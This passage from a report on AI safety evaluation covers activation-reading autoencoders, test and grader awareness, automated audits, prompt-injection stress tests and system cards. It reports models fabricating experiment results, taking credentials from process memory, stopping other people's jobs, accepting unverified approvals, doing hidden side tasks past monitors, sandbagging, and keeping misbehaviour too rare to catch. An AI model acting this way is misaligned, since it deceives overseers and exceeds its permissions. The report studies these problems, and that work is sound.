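That graph was a cross-check on a newer method, which turns an activation into a paragraph of English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes an explanation of an activation *h*, and the reconstructor uses only that explanation to compute an estimate *ĥ*. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser with −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², so an explanation scores higher the more closely the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression.

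Untrained copies produce nonsense. The researchers therefore started both on summaries of text snippets, for which they had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a model reading each snippet would attend to. They measure success as the share of variance explained:

1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation).

The reconstructions captured 30% to 40% of the variation in activations after the summaries and 60% to 80% after reinforcement learning, which still leaves 20% to 40% missing.

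The reward doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable, so the researchers had to check for both. They paraphrased explanations, shuffled them and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the two copies weren't passing a code hidden in the wording.

They also tested whether the explanations capture something the model uses. The system prompt included a hint that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model at one token, which made odd answers much more common. This is good evidence, but the set-up was fragile and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. A similar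 edit, meant to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked about half the time.

Perhaps the most convincing case led to a finding that anyone with access to the training data could confirm. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched languages. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

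The explanations also contain many false claims. One said that a text about Korean royal records cited a particular chronicle, which the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme are more often accurate than names or quotations, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But the researchers found these patterns by checking claims about the text against the text itself, and there is no such reference for checking claims about the model's reasoning.

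### Unspoken awareness of tests and graders

Natural language autoencoders have been most useful for investigating whether a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, which can't be determined from its outputs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6 at rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

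Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if the explanation of any one of them referred to a test. The resulting percentages are hard to interpret. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be counted by mistake. The method can also undercount. On the test that tempts a model to blackmail an engineer, it found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because 50 tokens out of several thousand usually missed the relevant sentence. Comparisons are more reliable than the percentages themselves. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one.

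For Mythos 5, Anthropic increased the sample to 300 tokens per transcript and compared three measures of test awareness: the autoencoder, a set of probes, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely the conversation was to have been a test. All three generally gave tests higher scores than real use, but they agreed only weakly. For test scenarios built from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores close to those for genuine sessions, while the other two measures gave markedly higher scores. Anthropic can't yet tell whether awareness has several components or some of the measures are poor.

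It also examined whether this awareness affects behaviour. On 200 scenarios, chosen partly because they made the model mention testing often, it suppressed three directions related to being tested or watched. Suppressing the one for behaving differently under observation made the model mention tests less and misbehave modestly more, mainly by accepting claims of authorisation it couldn't verify and by bypassing approval steps. In many of the most affected transcripts, the model still identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway. However, some of the meaningless control directions changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount. The experiment therefore gives some reassurance that the model wouldn't misbehave dramatically without test awareness, at least in these scenarios, but it doesn't show precisely how much the awareness improves the scores.

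Awareness of graders is a related problem that arises during training. Anthropic examined it in a somewhat different version of Mythos 5, again with 50 tokens per transcript. It separated passive awareness that a grader exists from exploitative awareness, where the explanations suggest the model is working out how to please the grader. Exploitative awareness appeared almost only in coding environments where another model judges the work, which Anthropic had classed as high-risk for this behavior. Both kinds increased over training. The autoencoder flagged far more cases than a monitor that read the model's written reasoning.

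When grader awareness was suppressed with three different directions, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its good conduct, or declared that it had followed the instructions. Its reward also fell. So at least part of what the model had learned in training was to present its work in a way aimed at the grader, as critics of reward-based training would predict. The code itself changed little, and grader awareness was low when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work.

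### What Anthropic did with the findings before a release

Anthropic used the method again to assess Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It gave a Claude-based investigator transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning, together with explanations decoded from the activations. The investigator looked for places where the explanations diverged from the transcripts. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

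The assessment describes ten patterns. In some the model behaved well but treated the situation as a test without mentioning it. One simulated user relied on it for emotional support over many months, and it repeatedly directed the user back to friends and a therapist. The decoded text called the exchange "a reward-model scoring example". In other patterns the model did something wrong and its activations suggested that it registered this:

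- It took an unauthorised action in what it represented as a fake environment.
- It represented a user as having approved something the user had never approved.
- It reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action when it had apparently already decided to.
- It broke a rule and described this as routine.

In the clearest example of fabrication, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that one version "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had no way of running code. The transcript alone is enough to prove that the claim was false, but not to tell whether the model was lying or confused. The decoded text included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which suggests a lie. Helping to distinguish lies from mistakes is probably the main thing the method adds.

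Anthropic concluded that none of this indicated significant misalignment, reasoning that earlier models showed the same kinds of behaviour. That is a weak reason on its own, because the behaviour could have been a problem in those models too. Other evidence in the assessment supports the conclusion better. Monitoring of internal use found no overtly malicious acts or long-running deception, and the restrictions the model worked around were ones that blocked a user's task. Inventing a test result to make work look finished is dishonest, but a model can do it without a hidden plan. Anthropic had also cautioned in the Mythos 5 card that a decoded phrase shows an association in the activations and doesn't establish that the model is acting on it.

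The transcripts were selected because they looked bad, so they can't show how common the patterns are. Every activation came from an early snapshot, which leaves unclear how much later training changed the released model. Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" at this release, but attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests. Reading activations helped explain behaviour that other methods had already found, and there is no sign that it altered the decision to release.

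### Cost, coverage and hidden motives

One reason for reading so few transcripts is the amount of computation required. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical, and long agent sessions often exceed that. Training also takes substantial computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end Nvidia chips. Anthropic's solution is to run lighter probes and monitors on everything and use the autoencoder on what they flag. Misbehaviour that they miss may therefore never be examined more closely.

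Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders could help uncover a deliberately hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. The biases produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and an AI auditor had to find their common cause. With a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed the chocolate habit but not the motive behind it.

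That is at least a fourfold improvement, but it still leaves a failure rate of at least 85% on a model with a planted secret. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. An autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but never the idea of exploiting a reward model. In a model without a planted secret, an auditor wouldn't know which layer to choose or whether there was anything to find.

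### Open tools and what outsiders have done with them

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024, giving outside researchers more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, and released a successor for Gemma 3 in December 2025. Anthropic released circuit-tracing code in May 2025, and within months groups such as EleutherAI and Goodfire were using attribution graphs on open models. The code for natural language autoencoders is also public. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets anyone try them on Llama 70B and Gemma 27B in a browser, and Neuronpedia accepts autoencoders that users have trained.

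Outside researchers have used that code to test the method's central assumption, that an explanation is probably good if it allows good reconstruction. They trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. One started from normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The two explained almost the same share of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but fewer than 1% of the claims from the one that started from false summaries were true of the text. For the one that started from normal summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21% before reinforcement learning to 7.6% after it.

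Anthropic's much larger autoencoders produce fewer false claims, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to Claude. But the experiment shows that accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that an explanation is true. The most credible findings are those with separate evidence, such as the faulty Russian training data or the habits that steering reduced. Outsiders can't run such checks on Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because reading activations requires the weights.

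### Full understanding or useful tools

Results like these have sharpened a disagreement about what interpretability is for. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 autoencoder, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks compute. He argues that someone who understands a mechanism can predict what it will do in untested situations, much as a programmer who understands a program can find its bugs. Gao and colleagues have trained small models with most of their weights fixed at zero. The circuits responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in these models than in ordinary ones, but these models are far less capable than the ones labs release.

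Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the other side in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They want researchers to choose a problem that matters for safety, measure progress on tasks with checkable answers and try the simplest method first. They prefer this approach because of their team's experience with sparse autoencoders. These had looked successful for years when judged by whether their features made sense, but they did worse than plain probes when the two were compared on a practical task.

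The dispute is largely about whether the checkable tasks resemble the dangerous case. Researchers know what they planted in Haiku 3.5, but a motive that arose by itself in training might look quite different, and a tool tuned on planted motives could miss it. But for decisions labs have to make now, the pragmatists have the better record. Probes did the bulk screening of Mythos 5, and the autoencoder that explained the flagged cases is itself a black box. These tools can't give labs grounds for saying that a model has no hidden motive. That would probably take something closer to the understanding Gao wants.

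Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As of December 2026, it could not yet do this. Its tools have traced strange behaviour to bad data and revealed awareness that models never expressed, which is more than they could do when Amodei wrote. But the measures of that awareness agree only weakly with each other, and auditors who couldn't see the training data found a planted motive at most 15% of the time. When training taught Mythos 5.1 to guess passwords, Anthropic's staff noticed by reading the transcripts.

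## Testing behaviour before release

People can read only a small share of what a model does. For the alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's experts reviewed hundreds of transcripts by hand, while the tests produced tens of thousands. Labs therefore leave most of the testing to other language models, which simulate the users and tools and score the results.

### Inside an automated audit

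Anthropic's broadest test of this kind is its automated behavioural audit.

1. Staff write a scenario. One might ask, for example, whether a coding agent will delete a database because a user claims, without proof, to have a manager's approval.
2. An investigator model plays it out. It writes the instructions for the model under test, speaks as the user and makes up the tools' results, or connects the model to real tools on an isolated computer. It can also rewind and try another approach, so one investigation may contain dozens of conversations.
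3. The model under test answers and acts. From its side, each of those conversations is a separate session.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, such as deception, help with fraud and acting without a required approval.
5. Staff read a selection of the transcripts and decide what the scores mean.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in about 2,100 scenarios, some of which continued real sessions where a model had done something destructive or reckless. Two investigator models each ran most of the scenarios, for a total of about 4,100 investigations. One was the older Claude Mythos 5, which also served as the judge, and the other was a variant of it with little training to refuse harmful requests.

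The judge scores every transcript on every dimension, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content. The averages therefore depend on which scenarios staff wrote, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. On overall misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, but it ignored explicit limits less often than earlier models.

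A lab can use comparisons like these to see whether its latest training made the model's behaviour better or worse. They are less useful for estimating how often the model will misbehave in use. Because Mythos 5 is both investigator and judge, the results will also probably leave out any misbehaviour that it doesn't try to provoke or doesn't classify as wrong.

Anthropic tests whether Claude models favour Claude when grading transcripts. It gives them bad transcripts, sometimes telling them that Claude wrote the text and sometimes naming another company's model. Mythos 5.1 scored the text about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told it was Claude's, the first clear bias since Opus 4.7. That is too small to distort an audit much, but even an unbiased grader can miss the same problems as the model it grades.

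### What 4,100 clean trials can prove

Suppose an audit finds no case of some serious behaviour, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server. If the true rate is *p* per trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

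The 3 comes from taking logarithms, since ln 0.05 is about −3.0 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With 4,100 trials the bound is about 0.07%, or 730 failures per million uses. Anthropic would need about 3 million investigations to lower the bound to one per million.

Even a bound of 730 per million is optimistic, because the trials are not independent. If a model handles a scenario well with one investigator, it will probably handle it well with the other, so the repeat adds little information. If both runs always had the same result, *n* would effectively be 2,100 and the bound would rise to about 1,430 per million. Different scenarios may also resemble one another, which would raise the bound further. The bound also holds only if the judge detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles again.

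A more basic problem is that the scenarios are not a random sample of real use. Staff write many of them to tempt the model, so failures should be more common in the audit than in ordinary work, and a few thousand investigations may reveal something that would take millions of ordinary sessions to appear. But this only works for temptations somebody thought of. Anthropic lists several gaps in its coverage, including very long sessions, work alongside other agents, languages other than English, and tasks that are impossible without breaking out of the test environment. The 4,100 clean trials put no upper limit on how often the model might fail in situations the audit leaves out.

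Before publishing the assessment, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft with the company's internal discussions. According to the resulting review, the draft's list of gaps did not mention that coverage of some rare but serious behaviours was thin. Anthropic replied that these were mainly behaviours "rare enough that no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", and called this an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

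A model could in principle exploit that limitation by deliberately keeping its misbehaviour very rare. If it misbehaved once in 100,000 uses, 4,100 trials would have about a 4% chance of including a case, while ten million uses would produce about a hundred. Because of this possibility, Anthropic tests whether its models can keep to a very low rate when told to.

### When the model recognises the test

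All of this assumes that the model behaves in a test as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, threatens that assumption. Let *a* be the share of tests the model recognises, *t* its failure rate in those, and *r* its failure rate when it takes the situation to be real. Then

measured failure rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *r*.

A model might fail 10% of the time when it believes the situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, its measured failure rate will be 5%, which is high enough to cause concern. If it recognises 99% of them, the rate will be 0.1%, and a few hundred trials will hardly distinguish it from a model that never fails. A good result is then almost no evidence of safety, because an unsafe model would be likely to produce it too. Recognising tests does not distort the result if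 the model fails equally often in both cases, but a lab can't simply measure how often it fails when it believes the situation is real, because that requires a test the model doesn't recognise.

The simplest way to estimate *a* is to have another model read the chain of thought and count the runs that mention being tested. OpenAI did this for its simulation of internal coding work and found such reasoning in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76%. Apollo Research, an outside tester, built six environments to look for deception and sabotage. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples there at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, while the older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the high setting. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap between OpenAI's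 figure and Apollo's, since OpenAI reused ordinary tasks from its own staff and Apollo designed its situations to tempt the model.

These counts miss awareness that a model doesn't write down, which researchers look for in activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by this method, awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. The article criticises Anthropic for publishing the rate without estimating how much, or in which direction, awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This criticism seems fair, because a reader who knows *a* in the equation but neither *t* nor *r* can't correct the score. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

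Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it would otherwise avoid, as Astra may have done in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises. But the institute noted that, in real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits. Mistaking a real setting for a test is therefore a hazard too. Anthropic now scores this in the audit, and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were much less likely than Mythos 5 to cause harm once convinced that they were in a simulation.

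The labs have responded in several ways. The most direct is to make tests harder to recognise. To check its simulation, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of sessions, one real and one containing Astra's simulated work, and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Anthropic starts some audit scenarios from real sessions, but does so sparingly because too many would tie the audit to a few situations. It also withholds parts of the audit because it expects published scenarios to end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise them.

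Another response is to discount the results. OpenAI thinks a test can be treated like one the model saw during training if the model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI also repeated its comparison of Astra and Sol using only the tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. Astra drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on those tasks, and 53% fewer on the full set. So the awareness Astra expressed doesn't explain its better score, although awareness that didn't appear in its reasoning still might. Apollo went further and refused to draw conclusions from Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, which was sensible because half of the samples mentioned a test and Apollo had only three days to run them.

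Labs can also try to train models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. As cheema notes, Anthropic asks this of Claude in its constitution. If training achieved this, *t* would equal *r* and the rate of awareness wouldn't matter. But to confirm that, Anthropic would have to know how Claude behaves when it is sure nobody is testing it, which is the original problem.

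A model could hide dangerous abilities by deliberately doing badly on the tests that measure them, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic used a grader model to check for this in 800 transcripts from the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5.1, and found no sign that it had affected the results. This is mildly reassuring at best, because Astra could underperform without being detected when OpenAI's testers told it to.

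### How much a score depends on the attacker

Results from prompt injection tests are also uncertain because they depend on the attacker's skill. Gray Swan keeps a fixed set of attacks that people devised in public competitions. Anthropic reports that, on 1,804 of these, a single attempt against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the lowest success rate against another developer's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

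But a fixed set tests a model only against old attacks. Gray Swan also trains automated attackers that adapt to their target. Two versions, an earlier one and a stronger one, each made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only the last column shows results with Anthropic's protections specific to prompt injection switched on. All the models used extended reasoning.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with protections |
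|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

A stronger attacker raised the success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 56.87%, with no change to the model. Opus 5 was more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 to the earlier attacker, but the stronger attacker succeeded far more often against Opus 5. A customer who had chosen Opus 5 based on the earlier figures would have picked the model more vulnerable to the stronger attacker.

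The Fable 5.1 figures also describe a combination of models, because Fable's safeguards hand some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in both tests came through Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the earlier attacker's requests, leaving only 369 for Fable 5.1 to answer. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 of the stronger attacker's requests. These requests were not independent trials, because they came from at most 40 scenarios and the safeguards determined which ones reached Fable 5.1. If they had been, the 3/*n* rule would put Fable 5.1's own failure rate against the stronger attacker below about 0.1%.

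Only an adaptive attacker revealed this weakness. Fixed attacks from Gray Swan's competition set succeeded at nearly the same rate against both models, in 1 of 1,653 runs served by Opus 4.8 and 4 of 5,471 served directly by Fable 5.1.

Anthropic calls the newer attacker a stress test rather than a forecast. It had practised on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. These differences are a good reason not to expect a 56.87% success rate in practice, but they don't justify going back to the 0.1% figure, because the fallback is part of what customers get and attackers improve too. With the protections switched on, the stronger attacker's success rate fell by more than three-quarters, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, which matters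 more when an attacker can keep trying.

### When a test reaches its ceiling

A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so near the limit that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt injection tests for this reason, and Astra already scores 99.99% on one of the replacements.

Saturation matters most when a safety decision depends on the test. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. To reach it, a model must also be able to build trust with people and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing. Anthropic tests for this by placing the model in a simulation of several social media platforms, with account bans and posting limits, and telling it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The campaign aims to discourage a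 candidate's supporters from voting in one scenario and to inflame social divisions in the other. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty and reports the median score at the hardest. It uses a variant of the model with reduced safety training, because the ordinary model refuses the task.

The variant of Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 out of 32 in the voting scenario and 28.5 in the other, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Opus 5. Both of the variant's scores were within the range that Anthropic associates with the threshold, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the campaign's targets were other Claude models playing people.

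The point about simulated people is strong, because persuading Claude in the role of a voter doesn't show that a real voter would change their mind, or that the change would last. Saturation is a weaker reason for the decision. A score near the maximum means the test can't measure the full extent of the model's ability, which is no evidence that the ability falls below the threshold. When the labs couldn't rule out that their models would help someone make biological weapons, they treated that uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards. By that standard, Anthropic should act as if the model had crossed this threshold until a better test shows otherwise. Anthropic says it is continuing to strengthen its protections while it develops such a test.

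The test was useful for only a short time. Anthropic introduced this version with Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and the card for Mythos 5.1 appeared less than six weeks later, on 1 September.

### A 24-hour check before internal use

A lab's own staff use a model before the public does, so some tests have to happen before internal use. Anthropic introduced such a check in February 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. Until then, staff could start using a new version as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. This time, the gain in capability was large enough that Anthropic worried a misaligned model could act against the company from inside its own systems. For 24 hours, only a small group of testers had access, so nobody else could use the model as an agent.

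Teams from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They ran the behavioural audit, including a version that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys, and it refused even under pressure.

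The teams found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, but the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't, or knowingly submitted wrong proofs. The teams recommended going ahead with internal use, which began on 24 February after research leaders reviewed the recommendation.

The check missed the most concerning behaviour, which Anthropic found only by monitoring later use. Staff recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked it to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped all the similar jobs that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In others, it took credentials from the memory of running programs. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable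 means rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

In a later review, Anthropic gave several reasons for the miss. The behaviour it feared most arises in long sessions on networked computers, which an investigator model has trouble simulating convincingly. Many of the worst actions were also rare. In monitored coding sessions, a model clearly covered up what it had done in fewer than one in a million transcripts, so a check of 10,000 sessions would have had at most about a 1% chance of including a case. Restricting access to a few testers made the check safer, but the model was given far fewer kinds of work than it would be a week later. The teams also had only one day, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

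Some of these problems have practical remedies. Anthropic said it would repeat the check for later models, rehearse it on earlier versions and run more of the tests in the software that staff use. After a model based on Astra passes OpenAI's own check before internal use, the company restricts access to it for a period before most staff can use it as a coding agent. A gradual start deals with rare behaviour better than a longer test would, because the lab can watch the model do real work while few people are exposed to it.

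The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that testing before deployment is necessary but argues that it can't be the centre of efforts to keep control of a model. A day of testing can rule out a model that misbehaves often and openly, which is worth doing before thousands of agents start work on a company's systems. But a fault that appears once in a million sessions will almost always turn up first in use, where a lab can catch it only if someone is monitoring.

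## System cards

Almost everything outsiders know about tests like these comes from documents that the labs publish themselves, chiefly system cards.

### From two pages to two hundred

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish a one- or two-page document with each trained model. It would explain what the model was for, how the developers had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. In one example, they gave separate error rates by age and gender for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

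That format suited models built for a single task. GPT-4 could attempt almost any task involving text, and OpenAI's system card for it, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long. More than 50 outside experts had looked for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI compared an early version of the model with the released one to show what safety training had changed. It was called a "system" card because it also covered protections around the model, such as usage rules and monitoring.

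Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, including weapons, cyberattacks and the models' own welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It publishes a card with every release, in which it explains how the new model changes the assessment in its latest risk report, a separate document that covers all its models and appears less often. The card sets out why the company chose particular safeguards and who gets access. But because it comes out on release day, outsiders can only criticise a decision that Anthropic has already carried out.

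*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a comparison of documents from four labs, proposes a good test of a system card. An outside reader should be able to follow the card from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to some account of the remaining risk.

### Following one claim about weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new type of weapon with that potential.

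For the lower threshold, Anthropic relied partly on automated tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It did poorly on another test, but Anthropic doubts that this test is a good measure of real-world success and plans to drop it. The company says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does.

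The model also did well on the automated tests for the higher threshold. On a task that involved analysing and designing RNA sequences, it scored better on average than at least three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had taken the same test. Anthropic considers such tests necessary but not sufficient, so it also asked experts to work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

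In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. Those two teams' plans scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from the experts, and one team without an expert beat a team with one on every measure. The experts noticed some technical problems that the model missed.

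Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. The model went along with weak plans and rarely came up with new ideas. It sometimes misreported published findings and presented guesses as firm estimates. A user without expert knowledge would often miss these mistakes.

The safeguards for CB-1 include real-time conversation filters, limits on who can get an exemption, payments to people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. With these in place, Anthropic considers the remaining risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible". It also restricts some legitimate biology research that could be misused, as it did for Mythos 5, although it judges both models below CB-2.

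A reader can follow all of Anthropic's reasoning about known weapons, but its judgement about new ones is harder to follow because no test score would have settled the question either way. The evidence is also flawed, because the experts used an earlier version of the model without its safety training, and Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses were more pronounced in that version. The case for staying below CB-2 may therefore rest partly on faults that are less pronounced in the released model. Anthropic says that similar faults are easy to find in the released model and that the difference reduces its confidence only modestly. The extra restrictions are a sensible precaution, since they apply even if the judgement is wrong.

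### How other developers' documents compare

Outside testing takes up a small part of Anthropic's card and is only partly independent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, and the card gives its findings in METR's own words. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran three tests, but relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

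OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers many of the same topics, but it puts the tests for catastrophic risks near the end, whereas Anthropic opens with them. Several outside groups contributed, including Gray Swan, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

Google DeepMind publishes full results in safety reports and summarises them in shorter model cards, so anyone who reads only the card misses most of the evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is close in scope to the Anthropic and OpenAI cards. It covers training, filters, account enforcement, weapons, cyberattacks, independent testing, and whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed.

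Other developers' documents have differed more in emphasis. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared documents for five leading models of 2025 and found the most extensive safety testing in OpenAI's GPT-5 card and the most detailed reporting in Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks and research that could be misused. Meta's for Llama 4 covered the model's environmental footprint, fine-tuning, safeguards and critical risks at length. Meta has since published a separate Safety & Preparedness Report for its Muse Spark model.

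Chinese developers appear to publish much less. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents, five of them Chinese. Only one of the five had a published safety framework or compliance standard. Few Western companies did well either. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card for the agent itself rather than for the model it runs on. DeepSeek reported safety tests of its R1 model in the supplement to a *Nature* paper, but only in September 2025, eight months after the model came out.

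### Late and missing cards

A card is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a new model, and several have arrived too late for that. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. It told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not published one. When the card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it "meager" in Fortune, partly because it lacked the results of attempts to get dangerous answers out of the model. He suggested that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have decided to withhold the results while it still called the model a "preview".

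OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, and didn't reply when Fortune (2025) asked whether a card existed. xAI published one the following month.

The "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models spend more computation on each answer. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a 2026 forum post, reports that one of its writers accidentally ran a set of biology research questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary version, which cost $6,000. The Pro version did notably better. It scored 78.3% on questions about scientific figures without tools, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. The writers looked for official safety results to compare with their own and found none for the Pro version, which OpenAI had released on 11 December 2025, eight weeks before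 Opus 4.6 came out.

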